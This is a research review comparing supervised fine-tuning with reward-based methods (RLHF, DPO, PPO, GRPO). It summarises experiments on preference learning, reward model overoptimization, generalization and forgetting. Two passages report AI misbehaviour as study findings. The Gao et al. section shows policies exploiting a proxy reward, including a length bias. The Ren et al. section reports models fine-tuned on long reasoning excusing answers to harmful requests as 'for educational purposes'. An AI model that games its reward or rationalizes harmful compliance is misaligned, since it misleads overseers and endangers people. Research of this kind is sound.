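Dubois and colleagues used SFT to train LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations. The SFT model then wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 other instructions. Crowdworkers compared the pairs, and so did a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from several language models and prompts. The researchers used the main methods to train models on each set of judgments separately. They measured win rates against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

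| Method | Win rate, simulated training and judging | Win rate, human training and judging |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| SFT on best-of-n responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| More SFT, on the preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| LLaMA 7B before SFT | 11.3% | 6.5% |

SFT on demonstrations accounts for most of the improvement over the pretrained model. PPO then added 11 points by human judgment, while further SFT on the preferred responses removed 6. Both methods used the same comparisons, but PPO also trained on 20,000 additional instructions. Some of PPO's gain may come from length, because its responses averaged 637 characters, compared with 278 for the SFT model, and both kinds of annotator favoured longer responses.

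The simulation needed deliberate errors to reproduce the results obtained with people. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the crowdworkers' majority about as often as another crowdworker did. But when Dubois and colleagues used it as the only judge, more optimization always seemed to help, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. With crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell as optimization increased. The simulation reproduced this decline only after the researchers used the varied pool of annotators and randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels.

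Although the noisier simulation was better for choosing a method, training on its labels produced a model that people liked less. Crowdworkers gave the PPO model trained on those noisy labels a win rate of 43%, about the same as the SFT model's, while a PPO model trained on GPT-4's consistent labels reached 50%.

### A proxy reward and a known true one

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can safely be optimized against a learned reward. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, or "gold" reward model. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

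The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. With 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gold score of the chosen responses falls to 0.75, although their proxy score is higher than at the peak. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

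Random error in the proxy explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then the gold score rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but never reverses it, so the fall in the gold score must come from some other kind of error, such as large errors in the proxy's scores for unusual responses.

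Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, whatever their size. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence and had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They did not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which each response has an independent quality drawn from a bell curve:

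gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about σ × √(2 log N) above average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, which limits how many candidates a policy can make an informed choice among. The allowed KL divergence sets a separate limit, and the tighter of the two applies. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%. Letting the KL divergence grow much beyond the logarithm of the number of comparisons also gains little.

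Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70 billion parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The upper bound applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, including DPO, so it gives no reason to expect that training a separate reward model should help.

### Why a reward model should make no difference

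*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from that puzzle. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that passing annotators' comparisons through a reward model can lose information about their preferences but cannot add any. The policy's own samples add none either, because no person judges them. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well as training it through a reward model.

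Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the two routes lead to exactly the same policy. Any policy defines a reward, namely the log probability it gives to a response. The theorem assumes that the reward models under consideration can express exactly these rewards and no others, and that training always finds the optimum. In its simplest version, the policy has no reference model and instead gets a bonus for entropy, or randomness, so that reinforcement learning maximises

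E[r(x, y)] + entropy of π

In the first step of the proof, the reward model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over the available rewards, and direct training minimises the same loss with log π in place of r. Both minimise over the same set of functions, so the best reward is r = log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that direct training finds. In the second step, reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). Since exp(log π̂) = π̂, this produces the same policy as direct training.

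Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and annotators choose A over B 75% of the time. The reward model learns to score A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.10. Reinforcement learning turns that gap into a policy that gives A 75% of the time, three times as often as B. Direct training fits σ(log π(A) − log π(B)) to 0.75, which also requires A to be three times as likely as B.

The result holds for any number of comparisons and any choice of responses to compare. A second theorem extends it to DPO and RLHF with a reference model. This version also assumes that the available policies include the best possible fit to the data.

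In a related theorem, Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple variant of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) has the same average update as SFT. SPIN treats each demonstration as the preferred response and a fresh sample from the policy as the rejected one. The variant penalizes every sample equally, whatever its quality, and the effects of these penalties cancel out on average. Sampling from the policy therefore doesn't change the average update unless something distinguishes good samples from bad ones.

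### The test on summaries

Swamy and colleagues used the Reddit summaries and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, with Pythia models, an open family built for research. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same SFT checkpoint on the same set of about 93,000 comparisons. For the route through a reward, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst. Researchers call this online DPO, and they call DPO on stored comparisons offline DPO.

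Using DPO for both routes removed a common confusion, since earlier studies had often compared offline DPO with PPO. The loss, the number of training steps and the other settings stayed the same, and only the pairs changed. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

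| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both sizes, although the theory predicts no difference. At the smaller size, training with the reward model improved a policy from 49.7% to 59.3%, even though the policy had already trained on all the same comparisons. A second pass over the stored pairs raised it only to 52.2%.

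Most of the gain over SFT, though, came from using comparisons at all. Online DPO scores 30 points higher than the smaller SFT model, and offline DPO accounts for more than 23 of those points. The SFT model had seen no comparisons, so the table shows the combined effect of extra data and a different objective.

Because GPT-4o might have favored the style of the online models, Swamy and colleagues also used a measure that needs no judge. It scores how well a policy fits the human comparisons while staying close to the reference model. A round of online DPO improved this score too. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern for iterative DPO, which fits a preference model to stored comparisons and then applies it to new samples. Iterative DPO consistently had a higher win rate against the SFT model than offline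 DPO did, but it used more compute.

### Six explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider six possible reasons for the gap. One is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because the policy gets feedback on responses it is likely to give. Tang and colleagues had reached this conclusion in an earlier study. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback adds nothing new, because it comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. They don't test this objection in a separate experiment, and it rests on the theory that their own results had just contradicted.

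Another possibility is that offline DPO, which sees only stored responses, fails to keep the policy close to its reference model. Researchers have proved that offline methods need much broader data for this reason. But others found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap, and some methods with no reference model do well. Swamy and colleagues accept that the problem contributes but doubt it explains everything.

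Online training might instead be easier to optimize. Since both routes used the same loss, additional samples would have to help the algorithm find a good policy even if they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

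Another possible explanation for the gap is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset in which every summary came from their own SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winners. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and a round of online DPO on top of it reached 65.2%. This gain of 8.4 points was only slightly smaller than the 9.6 points with the varied data, which suggests that variety explains little of the gap.

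A fifth explanation, which has more support, is that reward models may generalize better than policies to responses they haven't seen. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of computing a reward from the same starting model: a separate output layer, the log probability of the response, and DPO's log ratio to the reference model. They measured the likelihood each assigned to annotators' choices in held-out comparisons. For the 1.4 billion parameter model, the scores were 0.593, 0.567 and 0.526 respectively. The ranking was the same when they used the three rewards for best-of-25 sampling. Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because it doesn't account for why the separate layer should learn better from the same data.

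Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a reason, finding in theory and experiments that rewards computed from a policy's own probabilities rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens than rewards computed by a separate output layer. Suppose annotators prefer "Air scatters blue light most". Raising the probability of those words may do little to raise the reward for a paraphrase. A separate output layer computes the reward from the model's internal representation of the whole response, which may be similar for both sentences.

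### Judging as the easier task

Swamy and colleagues settle on the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can pick up the annotators' standard from limited data. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy optimal for that standard. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but follow no simple standard. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF is equivalent to direct training restricted to policies optimal for simple rewards, provided the model can represent those policies.

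The route through a reward can win without violating the data processing inequality, which limits the information in the data but not how well a particular learner uses it. This route adds the assumption that what annotators want is simple. When that is true, the assumption makes up for missing data.

Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. In best-of-n tests with up to 25 samples, a 1.4 billion parameter reward model chose among summaries from a 6.9 billion parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's size did. Making the reward model larger than the policy brought no clear benefit, but making the policy larger did. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were better, but their reward models started at 3 million parameters and chose among far more samples. Reward models may need to reach a certain size for this task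 and improve little beyond it.

The hypothesis also implies that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues ran two tests of this. In the first, they asked for two-word summaries, which are much simpler to write. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results against its own summaries. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%. With summaries of normal length, the same step had added almost ten percentage points.

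The other test made judging harder. The reward was ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE score that takes word order into account, measured against a human-written summary that the model never sees. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would have to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could copy it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

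Both results fit the prediction, but each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. The two-word pairs came from GPT-4o, whereas the other datasets contained summaries from models more like the policy. In the ROUGE test, the reward model may just have been inaccurate, which would make it useless however hard the writing was. A more decisive test would combine an accurate reward model with a task where writing is as easy as judging.

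With unlimited data, the advantage should also vanish, because the comparisons would completely determine the best policy. In the first version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that the full dataset is still far too small for the gap to close. That may be right, but several of the other explanations would also predict a constant gap.

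Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) support part of the argument with theory in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They prove that RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn the true reward in a constructed case where that reward is sparse, meaning roughly that it depends on few features. But they also prove that online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when reward models and policies can express the same functions and neither can express the true one. That condition could also hold for the Pythia models, and it doesn't require judging to be simpler than writing.

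Whether judging is easier also depends on the task and the judge. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7 billion parameter model improved little when trained to judge its own responses, and using it as the reward model did not improve the policy. The paper also compares three reward models built from the same 32 billion parameter model. The one trained on the policy's own responses worked best. The two trained on other models' responses became more accurate on responses like those they were trained on, but did not improve the policy. Swamy and colleagues' reward model was trained mostly on other models' summaries and still helped, perhaps because summaries of Reddit posts vary less than attempts at hard mathematics.

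### When reinforcement learning falls short

Zhang and Ranganath obtained less encouraging results for RLHF with a different design. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two public sets of conversations, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each set, they trained another copy of Pythia 2.8B to predict people's choices, then treated its judgments as the truth. This oracle was only about 69% accurate, but its disagreements with people didn't affect the comparison of methods, because the researchers used it both to relabel all the training pairs and to compute the final win rates.

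The true preferences were known exactly, which made it possible to calculate the win rate over the starting model that each method should reach if training found its optimum. SFT on preferred responses and DPO with a strong KL penalty both reached their predicted win rates, but RLHF with PPO fell well short of its own.

Win rates fell when Zhang and Ranganath replaced the learned reward model with the oracle to check whether the model's inaccuracy was the problem. Across four strengths of KL penalty on the Anthropic data, PPO had win rates of 55% to 70% with the learned reward model and 42% to 55% with the oracle. On OpenAssistant, the ranges were 58% to 67% and 44% to 54%.

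They then tried 72 combinations of dataset, source of preferences, form of win rate objective and KL penalty. No objective was consistently best. The training loss, which measures how well the algorithm optimized its objective, did predict the win rate. This correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), whereas the source of preferences and the strength of the penalty showed no clear relationship with the win rate.

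PPO was sensitive to whether the RLHF objective subtracted the average reward of the baseline's responses. The policy has no influence on this term, so it can't affect which policy is best, but estimating it from samples adds noise. With the weakest KL penalty on the Anthropic data, dropping the term raised the win rate from 52% to 70%. In one OpenAssistant setting, dropping it lowered the win rate from 73% to 67%. Zhang and Ranganath tested each model on only 100 prompts, so some of these differences may be chance, but the 18-point change is hard to attribute to chance alone.

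These results don't necessarily conflict with Swamy and colleagues' finding, because the experiments compare different things. Zhang and Ranganath measured each method against its own theoretical best, and RLHF has the most demanding target. RLHF's best win rates, 70% on the Anthropic data and 67% on OpenAssistant, are still about as high as the two-thirds that one round of SFT on preferred answers reaches in the ideal case. Swamy and colleagues compared two versions of DPO and did not use PPO.

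The choice of optimizer probably accounts for much of the contrast. PPO estimates each update from noisy individual samples. DPO instead adjusts the relation between two responses, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that it can calculate this adjustment without sampling noise. Online DPO keeps that advantage, and the Pythia runs also drew their samples in a single batch and kept only the best and worst of 25. Swamy and colleagues' design therefore largely avoided the difficulty that Zhang and Ranganath found mattered most.

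PPO can work well. In AlpacaFarm, it had the highest win rate of any method that people judged. Online DPO trains on the policy's own samples, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that relying on them too heavily can make training unstable and greatly reduce performance. Neither Swamy and colleagues nor Zhang and Ranganath compared PPO directly with online DPO, so their results don't show how much of RLHF's shortfall comes from PPO itself.

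## Experiments with checkable answers: generalization and forgetting

When a program can check the answers, researchers can compare SFT with reward learning by accuracy alone, without preference judgments. They usually also test how well the model performs when the task changes (generalization) and whether it loses skills it already had (forgetting).

### A card game and a navigation task with changed rules

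In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model saw four cards and had to write an equation that used each number once and equaled 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through real city streets, training with compass directions such as "northeast" before being tested on relative ones such as "slightly left".

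All runs started from a model that had already had some SFT. The researchers then gave it either more SFT or PPO with a reward from a checker, using the same amount of compute for each.

| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
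| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card game figures are the share of hands solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps. Reinforcement learning raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. The same happened when only the images changed. After training on black cards, the model's success rate on red ones rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training on routes in New York, its success rate in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

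The most extreme figure, 1.3%, may overstate how much ability the model lost through SFT. A model that keeps answering "northeast" when only "left" and "right" are allowed is wrong at every step, even if it has worked out the correct direction. The gains from reinforcement learning in the card game are also modest, since the model still failed 85% of the hands when they were given as text.

Reinforcement learning also relied on more than a score for each response. The model received feedback from the checker on what was wrong with its answer and could try again. With the same amount of computing, performance on the text version of the card game with changed rules improved by 5.99 percentage points when the model had up to ten checks per problem, but by only 0.48 points when it had one.

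Reinforcement learning could not replace SFT either. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every run failed, because the pretrained model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. When they started from a model that had already had too much SFT, reinforcement learning did not fix it, and the model kept applying the training rule.

### When supervised fine-tuning generalizes

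Chu and colleagues' demonstrations did not include long written reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that tries an approach, backtracks and checks its work before answering. They kept only solutions with correct answers and used them to train several pretrained models, including the smaller Qwen3-14B-Base.

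After one pass through the data, the results showed the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics, small gains in coding and science, and worse instruction following. As training continued to eight passes, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and finally rose above the starting level. Researchers who stopped early would have concluded that SFT does not generalize.

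Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 48.0%. But with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never declined, scores eventually dropped on most tests, including mathematics.

The content of the demonstrations mattered even more. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter model after training on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each.

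| Training data | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| The same, with the reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| Short human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
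| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 1.36 |

The short human-written solutions often skip steps, and training on them made the model worse at everything in the table. Earlier studies of SFT's weaknesses often used data of this kind. In the number game, Countdown, the model has to write an equation that reaches a target from given numbers, much like in Chu and colleagues' card game. SFT on Countdown raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions by nine points. The demonstrations contained no science, so the model probably learned a way of solving problems, such as trying options and checking them.

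The last column gives a reward model's average score for responses to open-ended requests from AlpacaEval. The model trained with long reasoning solved 66% of the competition problems, compared with 17% for the model trained without it, but its open-ended responses scored lower on average. A model can therefore be better at hard problems and worse at everyday requests, although people might have disagreed with the reward model's scores.

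A weaker model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained much less from the same data. Its scores barely rose or fell on all tests, and it kept writing long responses. Ren and colleagues suspect that it copied the length of the reasoning without learning how to use it.

Training with long reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. Afterward, Qwen3-14B often produced excuses for complying, such as that a dangerous answer was "for educational purposes". A rule-based check found such excuses in 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training. A test that checks only the answers to mathematics problems would miss this change.

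Ren and colleagues also compared SFT directly with GRPO, using the same 14-billion-parameter starting model, problems, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on other tests were mixed. This doesn't show that imitation is the better objective, because the SFT model learned from solutions by a much larger model, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts, scored by a checker. Total compute also differed, and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

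Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same dataset. The two models scored similarly on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with 69.2% for SFT and 71.4% for reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, reinforcement learning lowered the starting model's score from 77.6% to 76.1%, while SFT lowered it to 30.1%. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the length of the SFT run and the quality of its training solutions could explain part of this gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the data as the main problem and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the gap in models that handle images.

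### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Large losses of general ability after SFT are common in models that people use. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested 16 popular public models that had undergone SFT for mathematics or coding, plus three that they trained to estimate the nutrients in a meal. On average, these models scored 33.2 percentage points lower on general abilities than the models they were fine-tuned from. For example, one nutrition model responded to the text "Hello, world!" by reporting its carbohydrate content.

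Many of these tests measure whether a model follows instructions or keeps to the user's language, so the drop doesn't mean that the models lost a third of their knowledge. Tang and colleagues also reversed most of the drop without further training by giving the fine-tuned model's response to the original model, which then wrote the final answer. This kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the losses. They did not test reinforcement learning, so their figures don't show whether it would cause smaller losses than SFT.

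Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made that comparison in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared forgetting between models that had reached equal accuracy on the new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost much more. The gap was widest in mathematics.

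The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one on the new task's prompts:

predictor of forgetting = E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)], averaged over the new task's prompts

To study this with less compute, the researchers trained a small network on images of handwritten digits. The network only had to identify whether a digit was even or odd, so any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while the change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

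When a task has many correct answers, perfect policies can differ greatly in how far they are from the starting policy. Suppose the network is given a 4 and initially assigns a probability of 40% to "4", 10% to "8" and 50% to the odd labels. One perfect policy removes the odd labels and keeps the ratio of the even ones, so it answers "4" 80% of the time and "8" 20% of the time. Its divergence from the starting policy, KL(π ‖ π₀), is log 2, or 0.69. If the demonstrations label every even digit "8", SFT leads to a policy that always answers "8". This policy is also perfect, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30.

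Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the policy closest to the starting model π₀ among those that always answer correctly. The method starts from responses the model already gives and keeps the correct ones, so nothing pushes the model toward unfamiliar answers. The proof uses KL(π ‖ π₀) as the measure of closeness, but KL(π₀ ‖ π) predicted forgetting slightly better, explaining 96% of the variation compared with 93%.

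SFT can reach the same policy if it is given the right demonstrations. In the digit task, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the network least and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. They also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and the two had the same balance of learning and forgetting. Training with a token-level loss can therefore cause little forgetting, provided the training text stays close to what the model would already write.

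These results depend on a reward with a fixed maximum. Once all the sampled answers to a problem are correct, GRPO makes no update for that problem. A learned reward model may always score some new response higher, so training can keep changing the policy. InstructGPT was trained with such a reward model. When its reinforcement learning did not include pretraining text, it scored below the SFT model on three of the four benchmarks discussed earlier, despite a KL penalty. The advantage found with checkable answers may therefore not carry over to training on human preferences.

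### Why correct demonstrations can cause errors

Shenfeld and colleagues' KL measure predicts forgetting but does not explain how a change on one task damages another. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that applies to a simple classifier. The answers "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct for 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them. With SFT, the model learns this preference along with the content, whereas a reward for correctness gives all three answers the same score.

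The classifier uses the same weights to score answers to different prompts. When SFT raises the score of a favoured wording on the new task, it can also raise that wording's score on an old task, where the wording may belong to the wrong answer. Liang and colleagues prove that SFT then causes errors on both tasks early in training, even though every demonstration is correct, whereas reinforcement learning causes no errors.

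The proof requires a starting model that is perfect on the old task and has no preferred style, and a teacher that prefers one kind of answer more strongly than the other. Real models have preferred styles. In the paper's formula for the reinforcement learning update, the push on a correct answer is proportional to its current probability. If one correct wording starts out more likely than another, the gap between them therefore grows, so rewarding correctness also changes style outside this special case.

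The same formulas also support SFT's advantage on hard problems. On any one prompt, both methods move the answer's content in the same direction, but the reinforcement learning step equals the SFT step multiplied by the model's current chance of answering correctly, which is low on hard problems.

Shi and colleagues looked for the difference inside their trained language models by describing the activity of several models in terms of shared features, which are recurring patterns of activity. SFT quickly added many specialized features, while reinforcement learning changed the original ones more gradually. They picked out a small set of features that was more active after reinforcement learning on problems that the starting model had failed. Switching these features off made the trained model worse on a range of tasks, and strengthening them improved the starting model.

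### Limits in unfamiliar environments

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee broad generalization either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model to act in one of five environments, then tested it in all five. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

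The model's new skills carried over well to other tasks in the same environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Across the five training runs with this model, scores rose by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Training in the grid world lowered its score in the shop from 28.6 to 10.3.

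Chu and colleagues changed the rules of a task but kept its basic form, whereas a new environment can change what the model sees, which actions it can take and what it needs to know. Xi and colleagues found that models forgot little when trained in several environments in turn, which agrees with *RL's Razor*. Their main comparisons don't include SFT, so the results limit the claim that reinforcement learning generalizes but don't show whether SFT would do better or worse.

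### The model's own samples or the response-level signal

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses and uses wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry questions to separate these two differences.

| | The model's own responses | Responses from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Correct and wrong responses | GRPO | SimPO |

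The 1–0 Reinforce method samples responses from the model, discards the wrong ones and does SFT on the rest, repeating this as the model changes. SimPO resembles DPO but uses no reference model. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce behaved alike, with little forgetting and small KL divergences, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Forgetting therefore depended largely on the source of the responses and little on whether the method learned from wrong answers.

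1–0 Reinforce still uses a response-level signal, because a checker decides which responses to keep. The test shows that this signal can be as simple as a filter, but it covers only one task and a 3-billion-parameter model.

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own samples, as response-level reward learning does, but a teacher model grades each token instead of the whole response receiving one score. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates the benefit with a student that answers 21 to an arithmetic problem. The student can learn from a reward of zero that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic slip. The teacher's token probabilities can show where the solution went wrong.

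McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that the lab's model reached 70% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours, and that the method matched reinforcement learning with roughly a tenth of the computing. Both methods train on the student's own text, so a response-level score doesn't appear to be necessary for good results. But the teacher also provides information that a checker doesn't, and it must already be good at the task.

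Reweighted SFT instead keeps the demonstrations and changes only how much each token counts. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, outperformed ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% on five mathematics tests before training, 23.6% after SFT and 37.2% after DFT. For the general-purpose LLaMA-3.2-3B, the corresponding averages were 1.2%, 3.2% and 4.7%.

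Those models were trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, the source of the short solutions that did badly in Ren and colleagues' experiment. DFT may have looked good partly because it ignored much of a poor dataset. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested DFT on mathematics solutions with long reasoning, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | IFEval (instructions) |
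|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3% | 8.8% | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| SFT | 22.1% | 23.0% | 63.1% | 54.4% |
| SFT at a quarter of the learning rate | 21.3% | 22.5% | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| DFT | 10.7% | 10.1% | 54.5% | 47.3% |
| Proximal SFT | 19.4% | 22.0% | 67.2% | 73.0% |

DFT damaged truthfulness and instruction following more than SFT did, and it barely changed the mathematics scores. A likely reason is that the model had to learn a new way of writing. Long solutions contain words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a change of approach. If the model initially assigns these words a low probability, DFT gives them very little weight.

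Proximal SFT, the researchers' own method, learns unlikely tokens in small steps. It stops raising a token's probability once that probability is 28% higher than in a recent copy of the model, and it updates the copy every few steps. A token that starts at 0.1 can rise to about 0.13 before the copy is first updated, and needs about seven rounds to pass 0.5. The method kept almost all of the model's ability to follow instructions, with slightly worse results in mathematics.

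Lowering the learning rate of ordinary SFT gave much of that benefit without a new objective. Cutting the rate to a quarter recovered 14 of the nearly 20 points SFT had lost on IFEval, and lowered the score on each mathematics test by less than one point. In comparisons that use a single learning rate for SFT, damage caused by large updates may therefore be mistaken for an effect of the objective.

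### Which fine-tuned model to start from

Developers usually run reinforcement learning after SFT, so they need an SFT model that will do well after both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with many versions of the SFT loss, then ran the same reinforcement learning on each. The models' ranking after reinforcement learning differed considerably from their ranking after SFT. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a loss that ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability produced the best model after SFT, but that model was the worst after reinforcement learning.

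The researchers blame the difference between the teacher's text and the student's. A demonstration may contain a step that works only because of what the teacher writes next. If the student would rarely continue in the same way, learning that step can lead it into a dead end when it trains on its own responses. Their method, PEAR, therefore weights each token by how plausible the rest of the demonstration is for the student:

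weight of token t = product, over all later tokens, of (student's probability / teacher's probability)

Suppose the teacher gives the next two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.4. If the demonstration ends there, the weight is 0.12 / 0.72, or about 0.17. The practical version limits extreme weights, because a product over thousands of tokens can become very large or very small.

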